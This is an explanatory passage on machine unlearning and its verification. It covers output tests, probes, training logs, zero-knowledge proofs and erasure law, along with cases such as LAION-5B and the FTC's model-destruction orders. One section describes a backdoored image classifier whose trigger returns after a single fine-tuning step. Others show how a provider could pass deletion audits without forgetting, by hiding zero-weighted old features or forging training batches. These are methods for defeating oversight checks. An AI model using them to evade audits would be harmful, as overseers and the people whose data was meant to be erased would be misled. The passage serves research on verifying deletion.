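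The tests' thresholds may also need to change. In a dispute over unauthorized distillation, a false match is an unfair accusation, so it makes sense for SCOUT to identify no teacher when the evidence is weak. In a search for the letter's descendants, a false match leads to some unnecessary checking or retraining, while a missed link leaves a model uncorrected, so the company should follow up weaker matches than a court would accept. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that nobody used it, so the company also shouldn't treat a negative result as a reason to leave a model alone.

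## Tests and proofs that a model has forgotten

Suppose the company generates a new dataset S′ from the corrected base B′, trains a new student T′ on it, and tells the letter's author that the letter no longer influences the student. The author can't inspect the weights, so someone has to supply evidence, either from tests on the finished model or from checks on the computation that produced it. Tests can show that a deletion failed, but a model can pass them without having forgotten anything. Checks on the computation can prove more, but they still require far too much computation for a model like B.

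### Testing a model's outputs

Researchers mostly use three tests of a model's outputs. They measure the model's accuracy on the deleted records, use membership inference to guess whether those records were in its training data, or compare its outputs with those of a model retrained without the records.

The first two are hard to interpret without the third, because even a retrained model can fail them. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) counted a model as passing if a membership inference attack was right between 45% and 55% of the time. On a small credit dataset, the attack was right 70% of the time against models retrained without the records, so a perfect deletion would have failed.

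Tests can also make a deletion look better than it is. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, identify three common faults in tests on models that handle images and text:

- **Testing on the examples used for unlearning.** A model may stop recognizing those photographs of Tokyo Tower but still recognize new ones.
- **Testing on facts that researchers have just added by fine-tuning.** With the method NPO, such facts largely disappeared in the first pass over the data, while facts from pretraining faded much more slowly. The letter reached B in pretraining, so results on recently added facts, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, may be too optimistic.
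- **Giving every method the same settings.** At one learning rate, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min. At five times that rate, KL Min won by a wide margin.

Knowledge can also survive in a form that the test doesn't cover. After Chew and colleagues applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about photographs of the subjects it was meant to forget fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. Its accuracy on text questions about the same subjects fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%.

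Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a score that a provider could show users as evidence of deletion. It measures how far the deleted text's probability has fallen from its level in the original model, and how clearly this drop separates deleted from retained text. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested did well on all four measures: this score, forgetting, retention and resistance to membership inference.

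The proposed remedy improves the scores but makes them poor evidence of forgetting. It trains the unlearned model to increase the drop, then uses that model to filter the original model's answers. The original model, which learned from the deleted records, therefore stays in use, and the provider calculates the score itself.

### Why output scores can't prove forgetting

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score based on outputs alone can establish that a trained network has forgotten. Take any model that passes the test, even a retrained one. Add to its last hidden layer all the features that the original model computed there, and connect them to the output with weights of zero. Suppose that for some input the clean model multiplies a feature of 3 by 2, and the original model's feature is 9. The combined model's output is

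2 × 3 + 0 × 9 = 6,

the same as the clean model's. This is true for every input, so the two models get the same score on every output test. But anyone with the weights can read the old features, and further training can replace the zeros.

The proof assumes that the developer can add hidden units. If an auditor knows exactly which features a model computes and is missing only the weights of the final layer, enough outputs can determine those weights. Output tests can still show that a deletion failed.

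A fine-tune or an adapter built on the combined model could use the hidden features, but a student trained from random weights on that model's outputs couldn't, because a clean teacher would have given exactly the same outputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar problem in an image classifier with a backdoor. They had added a trigger pattern to 1% of its training images and changed the labels, so that the trigger controlled the model's answer. They assumed that the developer had found only a tenth of these images. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate from 77–100%, depending on the type of trigger, to 1.5–7.8%. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean images and eight poisoned ones brought the rate back to 76–100%. In a model that had never had the backdoor, the rate stayed at 1–2% after the same step.

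Retraining without the poisoned images the developer had found left the attack's success rate at 76% to 100%, because the remaining poisoned images taught the same trigger. Retraining therefore met a request to remove the images that were found, but not one to remove the behavior.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor with more access can use a probe, a simple classifier used to look for information in a model's hidden layers. Even a model retrained without the deleted data doesn't score zero on such a test, because that data may resemble what the model was trained on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore retrained five models without the digit 3 and compared them with small networks made to forget it by 14 different methods. After almost all the methods, the network recognized at most 0.6% of 3s, but no approximate method matched the retrained models on every probe. Some left the digit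 easy to recover, while others erased more than retraining would.

Cosma and Finke measured smaller traces when they tested four unlearning methods on ten tabular datasets, deleting 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. They compared each record's embedding in the unlearned model with that in a retrained one. All four methods passed the output tests on average. But in 10 of the 12 combinations of method and deletion size, the deleted records matched the retrained model significantly less well than the median retained record did.

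The differences were only about 0.001 to 0.005 on a scale where identical embeddings score 1. When Cosma and Finke used the average retained record instead of the median, the difference changed sign in five of the 12 cases. They also say they found no way to exploit these traces when an attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. The result supports the point that output tests can miss internal differences, but it's weak evidence that much remained.

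The second score doesn't need a retrained model. It measures whether deleted records lie unusually close to retained ones, with 0.5 as the expected value. For a network trained to classify faces by gender, the score for the people whose data was to be deleted was 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, and no method brought it to 0.5. However, a score far from 0.5 may just reflect the data, since retrained models scored about the same as unlearned ones on the tabular datasets.

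*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) compares a model's internal representations before and after unlearning, using retained records as controls. The method's verdict on whether unlearning had occurred was correct in 98.9% of tests with whole classes and 94.9% with individual samples. The paper also shows that a provider can pass output tests without changing the model's internal representations. But a change in representations concentrated on the deleted records does not prove that the model matches one retrained without them.

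### The missing reference model

The most informative of these tests require a retrained model for comparison. Cosma and Finke point out that this means doing the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

Retraining a descendant like T or A without the deleted example means repeating the whole chain from B onward. Cosma and Finke's first score requires the two models being compared to share a random seed, and establishing a normal range for probe results requires several complete chains. A company that had retrained even one chain could release the new models instead of testing the old ones.

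### Training logs and forged batches

Without a reference model, the company can offer evidence about how it trained T′. It could keep a log of the checkpoints, settings and data used at each step. An auditor would repeat the steps and check that each one produces the next checkpoint, within a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a company could forge this log. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway to the average of each batch. A batch containing 2 and 12 moves it to 3.5, and so does a batch containing 6 and 8. A company asked to delete the 12 could leave the model unchanged, replace the first batch with the second in the log, and pass the audit.

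In experiments on standard models and datasets, Thudi and colleagues found that they could replace training batches containing a given record with batches that lacked it and get nearly the same updates. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove that a record was absent from training. A company can prove at most that it ran a particular algorithm, and only if outsiders can check that algorithm's execution.

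The forgery works because the company chooses the substitutes afterward. Publishing a fingerprint of the data and their order before retraining would prevent this. A bit-for-bit replay, like Abdullah X's, would also remove the margin of error that most substitutes need. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that also fixes the data in advance and generates proofs during training.

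### Deletions that are exact by design

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also built models from which a record can be deleted with little computation, and they can prove that the result is the same as retraining without it. In these "written" networks, the features are fixed formulas that the researchers designed before seeing any data. Only the final weights depend on the data, and the developer can delete a record by correcting stored sums, as in *PrIU*.

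The new part concerns choices that a deletion might change. The training procedure picks the best of several settings, labels unlabeled images, and trains on those labels. A change to one of these labels can affect the next round.

If the final weights change by at most Δ, the gap between two labels' scores can change by at most √2 × Δ times the length of the image's feature vector. If Δ is 0.1 and the length is 1, the limit is about 0.14. An image whose best label leads by 0.3 must then keep that label. If the lead is 0.05, the label might change, so the program checks the image again. The program does this in every round and arrives at the retrained model without checking every image.

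Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 2,400 deletions, and all of them matched retraining up to rounding error. But the guarantee covers only the parts of the model that depend on deletable data or on no data at all. With handmade features, it covered the whole model, but the model classified only 49% of images correctly in a ten-class test. With features from a pretrained network, accuracy was about 98%, but the guarantee did not cover the pretraining data. SISA has the same limit when it uses a pretrained base. They didn't test language models.

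Exact deletion also doesn't hide who asked for it. In tests, someone with the models from before and after a deletion could identify the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98.

### Replay and trusted hardware

An auditor can check a deletion by rerunning the training, but needs the data and enough computing power. Alternatively, several providers can run the same computation and have a referee settle any disagreement. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) say in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this works if at least one provider is honest.

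Trusted hardware avoids the repetition. It runs code in a protected part of a processor, designed to stay safe even if the rest of the machine is compromised. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes how the hardware can produce a signed report that the expected unlearning code is loaded. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a version for SISA on Intel processors, which tracks the models that each record affected and updates them after a deletion. Xia and colleagues call this approach fast, but users have to trust the chip's maker and the protected software.

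### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove, without revealing its data or weights, that it carried out a computation. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to specific data or weights. It then writes the computation as equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes much longer than running the computation.

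Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that an earlier system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model. They consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques. Newer systems reach larger models by proving less. Xia and colleagues collected these figures:

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
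|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | A step of adapter training was correct | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step |
| VFT | A step of adapter training was correct | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| VeriDP | Training limited each record's effect and added noise | 11.2 million parameters | 0.34–8.5 seconds per record |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

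Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proves unlearning itself. It produced a proof for a batch of 50 records in less than a second, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds, but proving takes longer as the computation grows.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test text. The auditor could choose the letter and learn what probability the model assigns to it without seeing the weights. This order is meant to stop the company from tuning the model to the test, but a company that has just received a deletion request can guess what the auditor will choose. The proof also certifies only an output score, so a model that still contains the old features could pass.

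Even a proof of the entire training run would be limited by what the company checked for in the data. It could show that the letter's exact text wasn't in the training set, but not that no paraphrase of it was.

### Copies and students outside the proof

A valid proof covers only one model, so the company could prove that it trained T′ correctly and still give users the old T. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) identifies this gap in proofs of unlearning, and Zhou and colleagues leave it outside their method.

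Proofs of individual answers could close this gap, because each one shows that a committed model produced the answer. Xia and colleagues list a system called Attestable that proves answers from Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, at 53 tokens per second. If the commitment in these proofs matched the one in the training proof, users would know that their answers came from T′.

No such proof can rule out that the company kept a copy of T or that someone trained another student on S. A lineage graph can't rule these out either. As Salas (2026) points out in *Change-Provenant Supervision*, the same recorded graph could be complete or missing an arrow, and a program that reads only the graph can't tell which.

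### Rebuilding when the rules change

Salas proposes a way to manage models after a change in the policy or permission under which someone approved their training answers. For example, a company might train an adapter to approve refunds for 60 days after a purchase, then reduce the limit to 30. Some of the adapter's training answers would no longer be acceptable.

The company uses its lineage graph to find the targets that the change might affect, replaces them, and trains a new adapter. It then issues receipts containing fingerprints of the targets, settings and adapter file. Before the company can use the adapter, a separate check compares every target with the current policy, including those the graph didn't flag.

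Salas tested this with six invented policy changes, which together invalidated 40 targets. A complete graph flagged all 40, along with 16 that were still valid. When Salas removed one important arrow for each change, the graph flagged only 34 of the 40. The receipts still looked consistent, but the separate check found the six missed targets.

Salas also examined four adapters for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was trained on the old targets and another on new targets that differed in 32 cases, yet the two gave identical outputs on all 80 test inputs. The check of their training records correctly rejected the first and accepted the second. It also rejected an adapter trained on the old targets with new ones added.

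Salas doesn't present this as unlearning. The old adapter stays unchanged and is recorded as rejected. The method is also less useful for tracing the letter. A program can compare a refund decision with a refund policy, but it can't tell from a sentence in S whether the letter influenced it. The program would have to check whether the model that wrote the sentence descends from the letter, which again requires complete lineage records.

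### Evidence for T and A

The author is unlikely to learn much about T′ from output tests. The letter occurred only once in C, so the tests might have found no trace of it in the old T either. They would be more useful for finding an obvious failure, such as T′ completing a sentence from the letter.

Signed records would be better evidence. The company could publish fingerprints of the corrected corpus, B′, S′ and T′, each linked to the one before, and let an auditor replay parts of the process. But spot checks can easily miss the use of a single record. If the company had secretly used the letter in one training step of B′, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of replaying that step.

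The outside developer would have to fit a new adapter, A′, to T′. Of the artifacts here, an adapter needs the least computation for a zero-knowledge proof of training, and the proof could show which version of the student the developer used. The old adapter's proof would still be mathematically valid, since the developer did train A on T. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore calls for ways to update or revoke proofs after a deletion. But if T′ still carried some of the letter's influence, A′ could rely on it too, and the proof for A′ would be just as valid.

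## What happened when data were withdrawn or deletion was ordered

The letter and its descendants are invented, but people have often tried to withdraw real training data. Some researchers took down their own datasets, European law gives people a right to erasure, and a US regulator has ordered companies to destroy models. The public record shows fairly clearly what people had to delete or said they had deleted, but it contains much less about what happened to the descendants.

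### Face datasets withdrawn in 2019

In 2019 two popular research datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, disappeared from their official websites after critics raised ethical concerns. MS-Celeb-1M, from Microsoft, contained photographs of faces, and DukeMTMC contained videos of people on Duke University's campus. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) investigated what remained of the two datasets. To measure continued use, they read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something made from it.

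| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, the original DukeMTMC was no longer available anywhere. Researchers still used its images more often than those of MS-Celeb-1M, mostly through derived datasets. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of images of people cropped from the videos, had already become much more popular than the original. Removing the original therefore did little to stop researchers from using the data.

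The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so the full numbers for 2020 would be about 270 and 365 uses. The real numbers are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal.

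When MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were withdrawn, their creators did not clearly tell people to stop using the data. Microsoft told reporters that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized for breaking research ethics rules, but not through any official channel for the dataset.

The license for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution of the dataset or its derivatives. The license disappeared along with the website. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three repeated the non-commercial limit, and the other 18 had licenses that allowed commercial use. In online discussions, some developers said that nearly everyone assumes a dataset's license doesn't apply to models trained on it.

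*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) gives a lower count for a later date, reporting that only four projects were still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. A search of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, found only tools for cleaning the dataset, and the four projects came from a separate Google search. The lower number could therefore reflect a less thorough search rather than developers having removed the other projects.

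### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. The nonprofit LAION compiled it, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used it to train their model. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned* (2024), outside experts confirmed about a third of them.

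LAION took down the dataset and every derivative it knew of and could reach, and asked everyone else to delete or clean their copies. In August 2024 it released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B. As LAION (2024) explains, two child-protection organizations supplied 16.2 million hashes (short fingerprints) of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for its own entries in early 2023 and removed the 2,236 links that matched, without opening any of them.

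Hashes of this kind match only identical files, so this check misses a known image if someone has resized it. LAION therefore also removed any entry that a classifier rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. Altogether it removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset.

Removing so many entries also made it safer to correct derived datasets. LAION couldn't publish a list of the 2,236 links, since that would direct people to illegal material. Anyone with a derived dataset can instead compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete any entries that Re-LAION-5B lacks. Only about one in 29,000 of the deleted entries is a suspected link, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones they are. When the company filters S, it could likewise hide the letter's traces by deleting many harmless texts along with them.

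LAION also now requires people to give their affiliation before they can download the dataset, so it should have a list of users to contact if it finds another problem. It urged everyone still using the old dataset to switch, but it made no request about the models they had already trained.

The Stanford report recommended that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). When Re-LAION-5B came out, Thiel praised the improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In the same week, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, more than eight months after the Stanford report. Runway called this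 a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining, and didn't mention the abuse images.

Runway's removal didn't take down the copies and fine-tunes that other people had made. More than four months later, in January 2025, the nonprofit group Visualignment updated its own version, safe-stable-diffusion-v1-5, on Hugging Face. An undated page on the same site offers weights that a developer converted from another public copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and describes the license as inherited from the original weights.

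It's also unclear how much withdrawing these models would achieve. The confirmed images made up about 0.00002% of the dataset, and the main worry was what the models could generate. An image generator can combine things it learned from separate, legal pictures, so a model retrained on Re-LAION-5B, without the confirmed images, might still produce abuse images.

### What European law requires

*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines what the erasure rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mean for models that pass between many parties. The GDPR applies to controllers, the organizations that decide why and how to process personal data. Article 17 lets people have their data erased in certain cases, for example if the controller processed it unlawfully. Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless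 this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the controller made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers of the erasure request.

If B contains personal data from the letter, the company's duties depend on how it shared B.

| How the company shared B | Duty once it erases the data | Main difficulty |
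|---|---|---|
| As an online service only | Correct its own copy | Correcting B at all |
| As files sent to chosen customers | Notify each of them (Article 19) | Sending and installing very large files |
| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to inform other controllers (Article 17(2)) | Finding out who has a copy |

The last case is the hardest. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model, noting that Meta's Llama models have more than a billion downloads. Even in the second case, companies usually know only their immediate suppliers and customers, so the company could notify a customer who received B but probably not someone who built on the customer's version. Graßhoff and colleagues call such descendants "models in the dark".

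Even in the first case, anyone who collected B's answers through the online service could have trained a student on them, with or without permission. Correcting the company's copy wouldn't change that student. If the student's developer had broken the terms of service to get the answers, the company might not know whom to notify.

These rights apply to a model only if it contains personal data, which a developer has to judge from the model itself. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a model may not have memorized a given record, and that it can also generate personal information that wasn't in its training data. So even if B contains the author's name, that doesn't show whether T does. CNIL, the French data protection authority, assumes in *Open source AI project* that personal data in one model is likely to pass to models made from it. This is more plausible for a fine-tune than for a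 student like T, because the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested could rarely identify a teacher's records in its student.

### When a company may refuse to retrain

Authorities and scholars disagree about how much of a model someone can have erased. Garg and colleagues take a narrow view, under which the results of processing can stay. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, published an expert document, *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025), that takes a broader view. In that view, erasure involves deleting both the training data and its influence on the model. Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who go further and argue that Article 17 can entitle a person to full retraining.

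The French regulator takes a more flexible position in CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It considers retraining the most effective remedy, but says a developer can weigh the cost against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do. It gives two examples:

- A public figure asks to be erased from a large language model trained on public sources. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
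- A model for insurers reveals how much someone received for a claim. The developer must in principle find a way to remove this information.

The letter falls between these. Its author is a private person, but it's a single record in an expensive model, and nobody has shown that B reveals it. The company could probably refuse to retrain B immediately. The CNIL would then recommend a filter that removes personal data from B's answers, provided people can't easily get around it. The agency prefers a general filter to a list of people who have asked for erasure, because such a list could help an attacker work out who is on it.

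The CNIL also allows developers to handle requests in batches. A developer normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two more in complex cases. It may retrain periodically and use filters until the next version is ready. It should then send users the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. It should also encourage anyone with an old version to delete or replace it. For datasets, the CNIL recommends licenses that require users to carry out later erasures too, though the record of MS-Celeb-1M gives reason to doubt that licenses alone will have much effect.

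Methods such as SISA and replay depend on stored training data, but the CNIL says that a developer that can't identify people in its data need not keep it just to retrain later. The CNIL also warns that, as techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today. But a developer that has discarded its data by then can't retrain the model with the record left out.

The first obstacle may be finding the person's data in the model. In most cases, the CNIL accepts that a developer can't identify everything its model has memorized about someone, and lets the developer ask for help, such as prompts that make the model reveal the data. The person who wrote the letter would have little chance of finding such a prompt, since the letter occurs only once in C. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that developers could use this difficulty to avoid requests. The CNIL partly addresses this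 by recommending that developers say whether they have erased the data from the dataset, the model or both, and that they not rule out memorization merely because they failed to find it.

### Regulators' checks and a public family tree

In 2025, 32 European regulators jointly checked how organizations handle erasure requests, and nine of them opened or continued formal investigations as a result, according to Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes these requests as among the most common made under the GDPR. The check concerned erasure in general, so it isn't evidence that any authority has followed a deletion from one model to its descendants.

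In November 2025, the CNIL launched Genmod, a tool that lets users look up a public model's ancestors and descendants. CNIL's *AI* (2026) reports that an update in August 2026 cut a full search to about 20 seconds and made weekly data refreshes possible. If B were on Hugging Face, the letter's author could use Genmod to find fine-tunes of it and contact their developers.

Genmod uses Hugging Face's published records on models and datasets, so it has the same gaps and errors. The CNIL presents the tool as an experiment for studying how people could exercise their rights.

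### When the training itself was unlawful

A person may ask for erasure without objecting to how the developer got the data. If the developer never had the right to use the data, regulators can go further. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) says they may impose a fine, temporarily limit use of the data, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

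Any such order must be proportionate. Regulators may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, the cost, and whether retraining would fix the problem. One unlawfully collected letter would hardly justify destroying B, but the case for destroying a model would be much stronger if it had been trained mostly on stolen medical records.

The board then considers three situations. In the first, the developer uses its own unlawfully trained model. An order to delete the data would also stop the developer from using that data in the model. Without such an order, regulators judge case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful.

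The second situation, in which another organization deploys the model, is the closest the opinion comes to addressing descendants. The developer may have to notify the deployer of an erasure, and the deployer has to make its own checks, which should cover where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a violation. The checks should be more thorough when the risk to the people in the data is greater. Providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB warns that this declaration may not be conclusive.

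In the third situation, the developer has made the model anonymous. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the original violation shouldn't affect it. The developer has to demonstrate this, not just claim that the model is anonymous.

None of the three situations involves a student trained on another model's output. By the same reasoning, T would fall outside the GDPR if the company could demonstrate that T contains no personal data, even if B had been trained unlawfully. A company could therefore respond to a violation by distilling an unlawful model into an anonymous one. The student might still have skills that the teacher learned from the unlawful data, and the law on erasing personal data would offer little help to someone who objected.

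The opinion also suggests that a developer could wait for a while between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to object while deletion is still much easier. If the letter's author had asked during such a wait, the company would have had to correct only C, since the letter would have had no other descendants.

### Orders to destroy models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models because of how the companies made them, regardless of what the models contain.

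Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photographs. The FTC alleged that it had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement, in FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, set a separate deadline for each kind of material. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photographs and videos from closed accounts. It had 90 days to delete the embeddings computed from users' faces, unless the users had consented to them. It also had 90 days to destroy what the order calls "Affected Work Product", defined as

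"any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information"

that it had collected from Ever's users.

The words "in part" set no minimum, so the order would cover a model trained on a single user's face, even if that face had no measurable effect on it. In this respect, the order resembles causal exactness, because coverage depends on whether the developer used the data at all.

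The FTC used nearly the same wording in a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the order. It covers models developed "in whole or in part" with that data and again allows 90 days. A court approved the order on March 3, 2022, according to the FTC.

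The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its stores, was broader. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and "any algorithms or other products that were developed using" them, and direct third parties to do the same. Everalbum's order did not cover other products or third parties, and both would matter for a family of models.

Suppose the FTC ordered the company to destroy everything it had made from the letter. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, the company would clearly have to delete B, and most likely F, G and M too, since it built them from B's weights. The synthetic dataset S is neither a model nor an algorithm, so on a literal reading the company could keep it. It is arguable whether T was developed "in part using" the letter, because the company trained T only on S. The phrase "other products" in the Rite Aid order could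 well cover S, which would make it harder to defend keeping T.

The Everalbum order binds the company, its successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A similar order probably wouldn't bind the outside developer of adapter A if they had independently downloaded the model beforehand. Under an order like Rite Aid's, the company would have to tell the developer to delete A, if it knew about A, but the order would give the company no new way to make the developer comply.

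Everalbum and WW both had to state under penalty of perjury that they had destroyed the models, so a false statement could lead to prosecution. Everalbum also had to keep records and submit a sworn compliance report after a year. To check compliance, the FTC could demand documents, interview employees and pose as a customer. Neither Peng and colleagues nor LAION had powers this strong.

The Everalbum order required no outside audit, lineage graph or test of the company's remaining models. An employee could honestly swear that Everalbum had destroyed every affected model while a forgotten fine-tune remained on another team's server. The sworn statement would therefore be good evidence that the company had deleted the models it knew about, but much weaker evidence that it had deleted all their descendants.
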